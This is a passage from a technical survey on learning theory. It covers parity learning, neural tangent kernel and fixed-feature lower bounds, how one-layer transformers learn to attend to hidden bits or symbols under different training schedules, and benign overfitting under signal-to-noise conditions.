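on some parity. With k = log₂ n and α an inverse power of n, the network needs gradients of only polynomial accuracy, while the edge of any polynomial number of features shrinks towards zero. Most of the weights in this network are fixed by design. Malach and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons on the case n = 128, k = 7. When α was positive it learned the parity, although no kernel with as many features as its NTK could get much below a loss of ½.

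If the initial output is not zero, the NTK may have no edge. The second example allows hidden sets of any size from two up. A fraction α of the inputs are copies of one string, with +1 at the hidden positions and −1 elsewhere, and their labels are coin flips. The other inputs are uniform and labeled by the parity. No single bit correlates with the label, so the previous network design would have zero gradient. If the network instead starts by predicting −1 everywhere, its errors average −1, and the gradient depends on the mean of each bit, which is α for hidden bits and −α for the others. One step identifies the hidden set S and reduces the loss to at most α, all of it due to the coin flips.

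In this case the initial NTK has an edge of exactly zero, and p features fixed without knowledge of the input distribution have an edge of at most p/(2(2ⁿ − n − 1)) on some member of the family. No network of polynomial size with zero initial output can therefore learn this family from gradients of polynomial accuracy, because learning it would require the NTK to have a larger edge than the counting bound allows. Proofs about lazy training often cancel the initial output for convenience, as Chizat and colleagues and Arda and colleagues do, but for some problems this choice determines whether gradient descent can learn at all.

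A kernel can regain an edge if it is allowed to depend on the input distribution. Malach and colleagues build such a kernel by running gradient descent with every label replaced by zero and averaging the tangent kernels along the way. If the network trained on the real labels gains an edge of γ in T steps, the averaged kernel has an edge of at least min(γ/(T + 1), τ²/(2C²)).

### Attention heads that search for the bits

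A transformer could find the hidden bits by attending to them. In *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) study one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, on uniformly random inputs with bits 0 and 1. Position j has the fixed embedding (sin 2πj/n, cos 2πj/n), a point on the unit circle. Each head has two trainable parameters, which set a direction on the circle. Positions closer to that direction get higher attention scores.

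With k heads, each attending to a different hidden bit, the average of the head outputs is the fraction of hidden bits equal to 1. The feed-forward part has k neurons and computes the parity from that fraction. Its weights are set by hand and stay fixed, so training only has to learn where the hidden bits are. The model has 18k + 2 parameters, regardless of n. A fully connected network needs at least n parameters, because it needs a separate weight for every position that might matter.

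The parameter count leaves out the precision the heads need. At n = 100, the scores of neighbouring positions differ by as little as 0.002. A head with a direction vector of length 1 therefore needs a softmax temperature of about 1/2,300 to give a neighbour less than 1% of the chosen bit's weight. The required temperature falls as 1/n².

Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that gradient descent on the k heads shrinks the loss by a constant factor at each step, assuming that k is known and that the gradients are exact averages over all 2ⁿ inputs. The factor is 1 minus a quantity proportional to 2^−(n+1), so the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with n. The word "efficiently" in the paper's title can therefore refer only to the number of parameters. Exact gradients also remove the difficulty that uniform inputs create for gradient descent, which is that the gradients for different S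 differ too little for a learner with finitely many samples to detect.

The proof also has a gap, because it relies on an inequality that would imply that training drives the loss to zero from every starting point. Two heads that start with identical weights receive identical gradients and never separate. For k = 2 they act as a single head, which cannot pick out two bits that are not neighbours on the circle. The inequality therefore fails for some weights, and the theorem would need an argument that training from a random start avoids them. The construction still shows that k heads can represent any k-parity if the temperature is low enough.

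*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) studies how a single softmax head learns the AND or OR of k unknown bits, where k is proportional to the number of input bits. One gradient step is enough if training supplies the intermediate results, but no polynomial-time learner can train the same model from inputs and final labels alone. The paper likens this to an earlier finding that learning parity efficiently requires supervision of intermediate steps.

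Han and Ghoshdastidar's lower bound for frozen attention is on firmer ground. It allows any embeddings, any fixed attention matrices and m heads, and it lets the whole feed-forward part train. The model is thus more flexible than a fixed-feature predictor, and the counting bound does not cover it. Let α and β be the output and hidden weights of the feed-forward part. Whatever the frozen attention, some set S leaves a squared hinge loss of at least

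(1 − 2m/2^⌈(n−1)/(5m)⌉) · (1 − 5m²‖α‖‖β‖/n)²,

as long as both brackets are positive. The zero predictor has loss 1. The first bracket is close to 1 unless the number of heads is within a logarithmic factor of n. To reach a small loss, m²‖α‖‖β‖ therefore has to grow at least in proportion to n.

A fair comparison requires the frozen model to have the same weight norms and number of heads as the hand-set construction. At k = 4, ‖α‖‖β‖ is about 293, and the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 23,000. At n = 100,000, it implies that the loss is at least 0.59.

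If the positions are ranked by how much attention each head tends to give them, then with few heads some position ranks low in all of them. On most inputs, many other tokens outrank it, so it receives at most about 5m/n of any head's attention. Flipping its bit therefore hardly changes the output, but it reverses the label if the position belongs to S. The same argument works for k = 1, where the label is just one of the bits, so the difficulty does not come from the nonlinearity of parity. It arises because frozen attention cannot single out an unknown position, a weakness that also matters in the next section's task of finding one symbol in a long string.

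### A separation that holds for every input distribution

All the successful training results so far depend on the input distribution, so a sceptic could say that the network's advantage comes from distributions that theorists designed to help it. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed this as an open problem in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* If gradient descent on a reasonable network learns a class of functions under every input distribution, can a linear model over fixed features learn the class too?

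The standard measure of what fixed features need is *dimension complexity*. For a class of ±1-valued functions, it is the smallest p for which some p fixed features can represent every function in the class as the sign of a linear predictor, correctly on every input. It differs from the counting bound in ignoring the size of the output. A predictor can have the right sign everywhere and still leave a squared error near 1, even after rescaling, if it is tiny on most inputs. The class of all parities on d bits has a dimension complexity of 2^Ω(d), but it cannot answer the question, because standard networks are believed to find parities about as hard. (Specially built networks can learn them by simulating Gaussian elimination, which is why the question concerns reasonable ones.)

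*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) answered the question in October 2026. It gives a class that a two-layer ReLU network learns under every distribution, in time far smaller than the class's dimension complexity. The class comes from *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026), which had just settled a related question about statistical query algorithms. These algorithms receive approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples.

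Each function in the class takes m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits each. Every block has an unknown conjunction, a list of requirements such as "bit 3 is on and bit 7 is off". The label is +1 if the input satisfies at least one of the m conjunctions, and −1 otherwise.

The lower bound on dimension uses a theorem of Razborov and Sherstov about a table of function values, with a row for every input x and a column for each of certain functions in the class. If p features could represent the class, some matrix of rank at most p would have the same signs as this table. Razborov and Sherstov proved that any matrix with the same signs has rank at least 2^Ω(m).

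Patel's learner uses the fact that satisfying any one of the m conjunctions guarantees the label +1. If both labels are about equally common, at least one conjunction is satisfied by at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. That conjunction alone predicts the label slightly better than chance, and a standard boosting method combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one. To find the weak predictors, Patel uses an algorithm from Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren's *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (2025), which takes time 2^Õ(N^(1/3)) on N bits, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. A block has N = m² bits, so the algorithm takes time 2^Õ(m^(2/3)) on a block. The best earlier method took time 2^Õ(N^(1/2)), or 2^Õ(m) on a block, which would have given no separation.

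Barzilai replaced this specialised learner with gradient training in two stages. Each hidden neuron receives the m² bits of one block and their negations, so exactly m² of its 2m² inputs are on. The first stage takes a single step on the hidden layer, using only the sign of each gradient entry, so each weight moves by exactly 1, or doesn't change if its gradient is zero. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds independent random noise to each neuron's bias for each example. The second stage freezes the hidden layer and uses SGD to train the output weights, which is a convex problem.

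In rare cases, the noise makes a neuron active only on a small group U of positive examples. The training step then raises the neuron's weight by 1 on every input that is on in at least one example in U. Afterward, its response to a new x depends mainly on how many inputs are on in x but off in every example in U.

To see why this is useful, suppose a block has four bits, the conjunction is "bit 1 on, bit 2 off", and U contains the strings 1000 and 1011. The only inputs that are off for both strings are "bit 1 off" and "bit 2 on", the two ways to violate the conjunction. The neuron therefore counts violations, giving two for the string 0100 and none for 1010. If U contained only 1000, the neuron would also count "bit 3 on" and "bit 4 on", which don't violate the conjunction.

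**The cost.** Larger groups U give cleaner counters, but neurons with the right noise for them are rarer. Barzilai allows a satisfying input to trigger up to r harmless counts. Each example added to U can be chosen to remove more than r of the 2m² inputs from the count, so about 2m²/r examples are enough. The width needed to find such a neuron grows exponentially in m²/r, up to logarithms. The output layer must then tell zero violations from anything between 1 and r. A polynomial of degree about √r can do this, and representing it takes a width exponential in √r. Setting r = m^(4/3) makes both exponents m^(2/3). The total training time to reach expected error ε under any distribution is at most

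exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))),

compared with a dimension complexity of at least 2^(Ω(m)).

The gap is smaller than exponential because the network's training time is itself exponential in a power of m. If training takes time R, then m is about (log R)^(3/2) and the dimension is about R^√(log R), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponents. Allowing for these factors, Barzilai's corollary guarantees a dimension of at least R^(Ω((log R)^(1/3))), which grows faster than every fixed power of R but far more slowly than 2^R. The logarithms also mean that, with all constants set to 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound on training time drops below the bound on dimension only when m reaches several hundred million.

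The network may err on a fraction ε of inputs, whereas dimension complexity requires fixed features to give the right sign on every input. The lower bound alone therefore does not rule out a smaller set of fixed features that would reach error ε under each distribution. The problem was posed in terms of dimension complexity, so Barzilai's theorem settles it if one accepts the training procedure as natural. The network's wiring encodes the blocks, though, and the proof relies on the injected noise. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without that noise can achieve a comparable separation.

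## Finding one symbol in a string of any length

Frozen attention fails on parity because it can't single out an unknown position. An unknown symbol causes a similar problem, even if its position doesn't matter. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, study a one-layer transformer that has to decide whether a symbol s, which it doesn't know in advance, occurs in a word of any length. Whether gradient descent succeeds depends on which layer it trains first.

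### The task and the model

Each symbol in a word is drawn uniformly at random from an alphabet of d symbols. After each symbol the word ends with probability 1/(d − 1), so the average length is d − 1. With this stopping probability, a word contains s with probability exactly 1/2. The label y is +1 if the word contains s and −1 otherwise.

The model has one attention head, with a trained score αᵢ and a trained output weight βᵢ for each symbol. If symbol i occurs Cᵢ times, its total share of the attention is

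γᵢ = Cᵢ exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ Cⱼ exp(αⱼ),

and the output is

f(w) = Σᵢ βᵢγᵢ − 1.

The loss is the average of ½(f − y)². The ideal output weights are β_s = 2 and zero for every other symbol, which gives f = 2γ_s − 1. The output is then exactly −1 on words without s, and close to 1 on words with s if s gets nearly all the attention.

Under uniform attention, the s in "cbsca" gets a fifth of the attention, so the output is −0.6, which has the wrong sign. Raising β_s to 10 would correct the sign, but the output on the one-letter word "s" would then be 9. Raising α_s works better. The table shows the output on words with a single s when β_s = 2.

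| Length | Output, uniform attention | Output, α_s = ln 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.60 | 0.92 |
| 50 | −0.96 | 0.34 |
| 500 | −1.00 | −0.67 |

A fixed α_s still fails on long enough words. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this is unavoidable when the scores are bounded, because softmax attention then spreads out as the number of items grows. The average loss can still be small, because very long words are rare. Han and Ghoshdastidar show that the loss stays below ε if α_s exceeds the other scores by ln(4d/ε²), which is 14.5 for d = 50 and ε = 0.01.

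### Training only the output

With uniform attention and trained output weights, the best possible fit is a linear regression of the label on the fraction of the word that s makes up. Its mean squared error (twice the loss) works out to

1 − (d − 2)/((d − 1) ln(d − 1)).

This error is 0.75 at d = 50. As d grows, it approaches 1, which is the error of always predicting zero. The fitted output is positive only if s makes up more than 1/d of the word, so it misses a single s in any word longer than d.

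The same formula gives a lower bound on the error of kernel regression with the network's own neural tangent kernel (NTK). If α and β both start at zero, a small change in α has no first-order effect on the output, so only the output weights β contribute to the NTK. Regression with this kernel amounts to fitting β under uniform attention, and more samples cannot bring its error below the bound.

Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that for any other fixed choice of α, some target symbol s leaves a loss of at least 1/864, whatever the output weights. To see why, let s be the symbol with the lowest score. In a word with more than d other symbols, a single s gets less than 1/d of the attention, so β_s would have to be of order d to change the output enough. The output would then be of order d on words made up entirely of s. Such words have probability about 1/d², but their squared error is of order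 d², so they contribute a constant amount to the loss.

### Training only the attention

If β is fixed without knowledge of s, training the attention fails too. The sum Σᵢ βᵢγᵢ is a weighted average of the output weights of the symbols in the word. Let s be the symbol with the smallest output weight. Inserting s into a word that lacks it changes the label from −1 to +1 but can only lower this average, whatever the attention scores. The model therefore cannot classify both words correctly.

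Han and Ghoshdastidar derive a lower bound of 1/32 on the loss this way. Their argument also implies that at least one word in sixteen gets an output that is zero or has the wrong sign, so attention-only training fails at classification too.

A fixed output rule can work on other tasks. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, prove that a single attention step can learn the parity of two bits at unknown positions if the output multiplies the results of two heads. The same rule works for any two positions, but in the task here the right output weights depend on s.

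### How many frozen heads are enough

With H frozen heads, the model can fit d output weights for each head. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that if H is at most a small constant times √d and the norm ‖β‖ of all the output weights together is at most d^(1/4), the loss is still above a positive constant for some s.

The proof starts from the fact that each head has only one unit of attention to divide among the symbols. Some symbol s therefore gets so little that its squared attention share, summed over heads and averaged over words, is at most H/d. Adding s to a word then changes the output by at most about ‖β‖√(H/d), up to a constant. The proof gives a more general condition than the theorem: for large d, the loss is at least 0.015 whenever

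H ≤ 0.015 d/‖β‖².

At the theorem's norm limit, the result rules out up to 0.015√d frozen heads, so it doesn't cover even one head until d reaches about 4,700. At a norm of 2, the norm of the single-head solution, it rules out up to 0.0036d frozen heads. The number of frozen heads needed at that norm therefore grows in proportion to d.

With d heads, frozen attention is enough to find the symbol. Head i gives symbol i a very high score, and training sets the output weight for the target symbol s in head s to 2 and all other output weights to zero. This solution also has norm 2. A simpler fixed-feature predictor uses d features, each recording whether a particular symbol occurs. The counting bound for parity gives no useful limit here, because there are only d possible targets and a single frozen head supplies d features. So the theorem separates trained attention from a limited number of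 frozen heads, but not from fixed-feature predictors in general.

Han and Ghoshdastidar do not know whether the norm limit is necessary. They consider it mild because the solutions they know of have norm 2 or less, but their examples have trained attention. A model with several frozen heads might need large output weights of opposite signs to amplify small differences between heads, and the limit excludes such weights.

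### Why attention cannot go first

In the two-layer networks of Ba and colleagues, one step on the hidden weights followed by refitting the output was enough to learn useful features. The corresponding schedule for this transformer is one gradient step on α, starting from uniform attention, followed by training β to convergence. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that this schedule fails for any step size and any initial β chosen without knowledge of s. If d is at least 9, there is some s for which the loss after training is at least 1/6,912.

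The reason is a cancellation. Raising the score αᵢ changes the output on a word in proportion to

γᵢ(βᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼγⱼ),

and these changes sum to zero over the symbols in the word. Now let each symbol in turn be the target. Only words that contain the target affect the gradient of its own score, and all of them have label +1. The error on a given word is therefore the same for every target it contains, so the pushes on the targets' own scores also cancel. For at least one target, the step does not raise the score. That symbol remains diluted in a constant fraction of long words, and the argument against output-only training applies again.

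### One output step, then one attention step

The schedule that works starts with α = β = 0. It takes one step on the output weights, then one step on the attention scores, and then trains the output weights to convergence. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that it reaches any loss ε > 0 for every target s.

In the first phase, the output is −1 on every word, so only words containing s have an error. The step raises each symbol's output weight in proportion to the average fraction of those words that the symbol makes up. At d = 50, this fraction is 0.04 for s and 0.0196 for each other symbol, so a step of size 20 gives β_s = 0.8 and βⱼ = 0.39 for the others.

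This difference gives the attention step its direction. The increase in α_s is proportional to

(β_s − βⱼ) · E[(y − f) γ_s(1 − γ_s)].

The expectation is positive, because only words with s contribute and their outputs are still too low. Attention moves towards s because β_s is now the largest output weight. If all output weights were equal, moving attention between symbols would not change the output, and the gradient would be zero. A single very large step gives s nearly all the attention.

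Finally, training moves β_s towards 2 and the other output weights towards zero. Attention is fixed at this stage, so the problem is convex. For d = 50, ε = 0.01 and a first step of size 20, the theorem requires an attention step of size at least 25,000 and about 2,260 final steps on the output weights.

The theorem limits the first step to less than (d − 1)/2, which keeps β_s below 1. The output is therefore still negative on every word after two phases, and the third phase is needed even to get the signs right. Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments used a first step equivalent to 33 at d = 50. This makes β_s about 1.33 and the other weights about 0.65, which is why the model classified every test word correctly after two phases. The third phase then only reduced the squared error.

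With a finite sample, on the order of d ln d examples are enough for the first two phases, and on the order of (ln d)/ε fresh examples are enough for the third. The first phase has to estimate d average shares, each about 1/d, accurately enough to distinguish s from the rest. The proof's constants are so large that at d = 50 it requires hundreds of millions of examples, whereas the experiments used 12,500.

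Han and Ghoshdastidar leave open whether training needs d ln d examples. Far fewer examples contain enough information to find s. A wrong symbol is consistent with a random labelled word about two thirds of the time, so a learner that rules out inconsistent symbols needs only on the order of ln d examples, or about 17 at d = 50.

### Results on six tasks

Han and Ghoshdastidar compared the schedules on five more tasks. For OR, a word is positive if it contains at least one of two unknown symbols, and for AND it must contain both. In even pairs, the model has to decide whether the first and last symbols of a binary string are the same. In the in-context bigram task, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predict the symbol that followed it. In single-location regression, the target depends on one of ten tokens, which the model has to locate.

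The table gives test accuracy averaged over 50 random starts, except for single-location regression, where it gives the test error.

| Schedule | Occurrence | OR | AND | Even pairs | Bigram | Single location (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
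| Attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Output step, attention step | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| All three phases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Output-only training on the occurrence task reached a mean squared error of 0.74, close to the 0.75 given by the formula for uniform attention. Its accuracy was still 0.86, so a model can classify most strings correctly despite the lower bound on its loss. Accuracy varied much more between random starts with the attention-first schedule (standard deviation 0.13) than with output-only training (0.01). This would be expected if the random output weights sometimes push attention towards s.

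AND is the exception. One head cannot express it, so the model had four heads, and the attention phase took 1,250 steps instead of one step. Joint training reliably made two heads attend to the two targets. Under the three-phase schedule, the second head often failed to settle on its target. Attention-only training did about as well, perhaps because some heads' random output weights already favoured a target. If so, the order of training may matter less in models with many heads.

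### Which layer learns first

When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers together on the occurrence task, the output weights separated first. Attention to s exceeded attention to the next most attended symbol by an average of 0.1 only at step 31, and by 0.9 at step 127. The output weights were also ahead on the other tasks, though only briefly on even pairs.

Earlier work found the same order. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) reports that a translation model first learns which words translate to which from co-occurrence statistics, while attention is still untrained, and that this knowledge then drives what attention learns. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues froze different parts of a two-layer transformer for the first 300 steps of an in-context bigram task. The key-query matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been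 trained, but the output matrix could learn the right associations while attention was nearly uniform.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that joint training from random weights follows a similar order. The task is to detect whether two given words both occur in a text of fixed length. The linear layer first learns to classify every training example correctly, while attention stays near its initial state and the loss remains large. Attention then changes and helps reduce the loss. Correct classification without trained attention is easier here because, with the length fixed, uniform attention dilutes each word by the same factor in every text.

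Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, derived the growth rates for a simplified next-token task. Starting from zero, the attention scores grow at a rate proportional to the size of the output weights, so they cannot start growing before the output weights do. Until attention saturates, the output weights grow like ln t and the attention scores like r(ln t)², where r is the ratio of the attention learning rate to the output learning rate.

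The order of learning therefore does not determine how sharp attention becomes. In their simulations, the loss approached zero at every ratio r, but attention stayed nearly uniform at r = 0.01 and put almost all its weight on relevant tokens at r = 100. Uniform attention is enough in that setting because the sequences have a fixed length and a fixed number of relevant tokens. It is not enough for the occurrence task, because it gives a single s less weight as the word gets longer.

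Attention can also stop learning before the linear layer does. For the even pairs task, Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) proved in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* that both layers grow in an early phase, after which attention barely changes while the linear layer keeps growing logarithmically. Their training schedule cuts the attention learning rate by a large factor between the two phases, so the schedule causes part of this slowdown.

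The lower bounds for frozen attention apply to a single layer with fixed embeddings, where freezing α fixes how strongly the head weights each symbol. In a deeper transformer, training can still change attention when the query and key weights are frozen, because training the earlier layers changes the vectors those weights act on. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) found that transformers with frozen query and key weights still formed induction heads, the circuits that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, and performed nearly as well as standard transformers at language modelling. Models with attention scores frozen at random values could not form these circuits.

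## Signal and noise patches: what the signal-to-noise conditions separate

In the occurrence task, irrelevant symbols come from a finite alphabet and recur from word to word, whereas no two image backgrounds are alike. A network can therefore fit its training labels by memorising the backgrounds, without learning anything about the objects. Several theorems determine when gradient descent learns the object, under conditions that combine the signal-to-noise ratio with the number of examples. The networks in these theorems leave the kernel regime, but most of the theorems don't compare them with a kernel, and a linear predictor can often learn the same data.

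### The patch model

An input consists of a few vectors of d numbers, called patches or tokens. One of them is the signal yμ, where y = ±1 is the label and μ is a fixed vector. The others are Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, usually with the component along μ removed. A noise patch has length about σ√d, so the ratio

SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d)

compares the length of the signal with that of one noise patch. (Nguyen and Barbier's ratio instead described a single hidden feature of a teacher network.)

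The simplest case has one noise patch ξ and a linear predictor f = w·(yμ + ξ). Let N be the number of training examples. Starting from w = 0, one gradient step on the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)) gives, with a convenient step size,

w = μ + (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢξᵢ.

Every example pushes w along μ, but only example i pushes it along ξᵢ. On that example, the signal contributes ‖μ‖² to yᵢf, and the example's own noise contributes ‖ξᵢ‖²/N, or about σ²d/N. The ratio of the two contributions is

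N‖μ‖²/(σ²d) = N·SNR².

With d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10, the SNR is 0.1, and the signal and noise contributions are equal at N = 100. With fewer examples, the predictor fits its training labels mainly through the noise. This is possible because the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimension, so fitting one barely affects the others.

Overfitting is called benign if a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still has a small test loss, and harmful if the test loss stays large.

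### Convolutional networks and the power of the SNR

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved a boundary of this kind for a network that applies the same m filters to a signal patch and a noise patch. The activation is max(0, z)^q with q > 2, and training changes only the filters. If N·SNR^q is at least of order one, up to logarithmic factors, gradient descent reaches any small training loss ε with a test loss of at most 6ε + exp(−N²). If N·SNR^q is small enough, gradient descent reaches the same training loss, but the test loss remains above a positive constant.

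The power q comes from the activation. If z is a filter's response to a patch, the gradient contains the derivative qz^(q−1), so z grows at a rate c·z^(q−1), where c is proportional to ‖μ‖² for the signal and to σ²d/N for one noise vector. Starting from z₀, the response takes about 1/(c·z₀^(q−2)) to reach order one. With random initial weights of size σ₀, z₀ is about σ₀‖μ‖ for the signal and σ₀σ√d for the noise. The noise therefore takes N·SNR^q times as long as the signal. When the SNR is below 1, the signal starts with the smaller response, and a larger q delays it further relative to the noise. At an SNR of 0.1, the boundary for q = 3 is at about 1,000 examples instead of 100.

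The proof needs small initial weights. For q = 3, the initial responses can be at most about 1/(m²N), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 0.0001 for m = 10 and N = 100. A filter's contribution to the NTK is proportional to the square of the activation's derivative, so for q = 3 it grows as the fourth power of the filter's response. A rise in the response from 0.0001 to 1 increases that contribution by a factor of 10¹⁶. Small initial weights therefore let the kernel change, whereas the large output factor of Chizat and colleagues keeps it fixed. Cao and colleagues note that their weights can move a distance polynomial in m, while proofs in the kernel regime keep this distance bounded.

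The kernel changes this much on both sides of the boundary. Below it, the filters move far from their starting values to fit individual noise vectors, so training passes the movement test for feature learning even though the network learns nothing useful.

*On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies the case q = 2, with a separate signal vector for each class. Responses now grow exponentially. If the signal's growth rate is twice the noise's, the noise grows only a thousandfold in the time the signal grows a millionfold. Classification therefore switches sharply between learning mostly signal and learning mostly noise at a constant value of N·SNR².

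The switch depends on the training objective. Han and colleagues also trained a similar network as a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to its inputs. They proved that its training path contains a stationary point where the ratio of signal responses to noise responses is of order N·SNR². Near the boundary, such a model learns both signal and noise, while a classifier would learn only one.

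### The same boundary with attention

*Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for one softmax attention head with M tokens. Training changes the query, key and value matrices, while the output weights stay fixed. The signal token is μ₊ or μ₋, depending on the class, and the two vectors are orthogonal and equally long. One noise token is stronger than the others, with standard deviation 5√M·σ. If N·SNR² is large enough, the training and test losses both become small. If N·SNR² is small enough, the training loss still falls but the test loss stays constant.

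The proof divides training into three stages. The initial scores are small, so attention starts out nearly uniform. In the first stage, the values learn until their response to the signal is at least 3M times their response to any noise token. In the second stage, this difference shifts attention towards the signal, as in Han and Ghoshdastidar's occurrence task, where attention could learn only after the output weights had. The value response grows linearly in time during this second stage, and the score differences grow logarithmically. By the last stage, the signal tokens in the training inputs receive almost all the attention, and the loss converges.

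On a new input, attention may be much less selective, because the noise tokens also act as queries and queries from new noise do not systematically attend more to the signal. The proof therefore bounds the test loss mainly through the learned values. It does not show that the trained attention pattern is necessary on new inputs.

The table gives the main size conditions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d_h is the dimension of the attention head and ε is the target training loss.

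| | Width | Input dimension d, at least | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, q = 3 | m at least polylogarithmic in d | m⁴N⁴ | N·SNR³ |
| Han and colleagues, classification | m at least log N | N⁷m⁵ | N·SNR² |
| Jiang and colleagues | d_h at least max(SNR⁴, SNR⁻⁴)·N²/ε² | N²d_h/ε² | N·SNR² |

For N = 100, an SNR of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the transformer theorem requires a head dimension of about 10¹⁰ and an input dimension of about 10¹⁶. Jiang and colleagues conclude that transformers need fewer samples than the convolutional network of Cao and colleagues when the SNR is below 1. But this is little evidence that attention itself reduces the number of samples needed, because the quadratic convolutional network has the same N·SNR² boundary.

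In simulations with 16 tokens and d = 1,024, the boundary followed the curve N·SNR² = 1,000. Most of that constant comes from defining the SNR with the weaker noise tokens. The strong token's noise is 20 times as large, so measuring the SNR against it lowers the constant to 2.5. The first stage of the proof requires a much larger N·SNR² than the simulations did, above 1,500M³, or about six million for M = 16 tokens. The simulations used only 2 to 20 training examples, so the SNR was above 7 along the curve, and the boundary was not tested at low SNR.

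### A linear predictor without the boundary

The step that gave N·SNR² describes how a linear predictor fits its training examples. On a new input, the signal still contributes ‖μ‖², but the memorised noise vectors have random inner products with the new noise. Averaged over N examples, they contribute only about ±σ²√(d/N). The signal is therefore larger than the typical noise by a factor of

SNR²·√(Nd).

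The table uses the earlier values, d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10.

| N | Signal | Own noise, training example | Typical noise, new input | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 16% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 3 | practically 0 |

With ten examples, noise accounts for ten elevenths of the fit on the training data, yet the predictor classifies almost every new input correctly. Training it to convergence hardly changes this, because the maximum-margin solution, which gradient descent approaches on the logistic loss, combines μ and the noise vectors in nearly the same proportions.

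A linear predictor can therefore succeed where Cao and colleagues prove that the network's test loss stays constant. For example, q = 3, m = 10, N = 100 and d = 10¹² meet their dimension condition if the constants are 1. With these values, the network's boundary is at an SNR of about 0.22, but the linear predictor's signal is still ten times its typical noise at an SNR of 0.001.

The same holds for the transformer. With attention frozen at uniform weights and only the values trained, the model is a linear predictor on the average token. The conditions of Jiang and colleagues imply that N·d·SNR⁴ is at least of order N⁵/ε⁴, so this predictor classifies new inputs accurately wherever their theorems apply, including in the harmful regime.

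The theorems bound the test loss, not the fraction of errors. A model can have a constant test loss without making frequent mistakes, because outputs that have the right sign but are close to zero give a logistic loss near log 2, or 0.69. A linear predictor with the right direction can reduce its loss by scaling up its output.

The N·SNR² conditions separate learning the signal from memorising noise for a given architecture and training procedure, but they do not separate networks from fixed-feature predictors. The small starting weights put the proofs outside the kernel regime, but that alone doesn't show that a kernel would fail. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to ordinary ReLU. According to Jiang and colleagues, such ReLU results also need ‖μ‖ itself to be large enough.

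### Attention trained on wrong labels

In the results so far, every training label is correct, so the signal alone is enough to fit the data. Sakamoto and Sato (2025) flip a small fraction of the labels in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, so a model that fits every example must memorise some of them.

The linear output ν is fixed and already points along the class signals, and only the attention is trained, through a query-key matrix W and a query vector p. Each input has a signal token, pure noise tokens, and weakly relevant tokens with a faint signal. One of the weakly relevant tokens points to the wrong class, so the model can fit a flipped label by attending to it.

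The theorem applies when SNR² is at least of order d^(−1/4), the number of tokens is fixed, and attention is nearly uniform at the start. If N·SNR² is large, the trained attention selects the signal token in every example, so the model fits the correct labels but not the flipped ones. If N·SNR² is small, the model fits all the labels, including the flipped ones, and still classifies new inputs correctly after enough training. Given the lower bound on SNR², this second case requires N to be well below d^(1/4), which is only 10 at d = 10,000. When SNR² falls well below d^(−1/2), random inner products between noise vectors dominate the scores, and Sakamoto and Sato expect harmful overfitting.

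When N·SNR² is small, the guaranteed training time contains the factor exp(1/(N·SNR²)). Attention to the class signal grows only as N·SNR² times the logarithm of time, so halving N·SNR² squares this factor. At N·SNR² = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at 0.05 it is about 500 million. Sakamoto and Sato connect this with grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fit its training data. But the theorem guarantees low test error only at the end of this time and gives no lower bound on the error before then.

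Because the output is fixed, this is a weak test of whether attention has to learn. Uniform attention averages the token scores, and ν separates the classes well if ‖μ‖ is much larger than σ, which the theorem assumes. The table compares the accuracy in the paper's simulations, which use 20 training examples, eight tokens, σ = 1 and 20% flipped labels, with the accuracy that uniform attention would have with the same ν.

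| d | ‖μ‖ | N·SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy, uniform attention |
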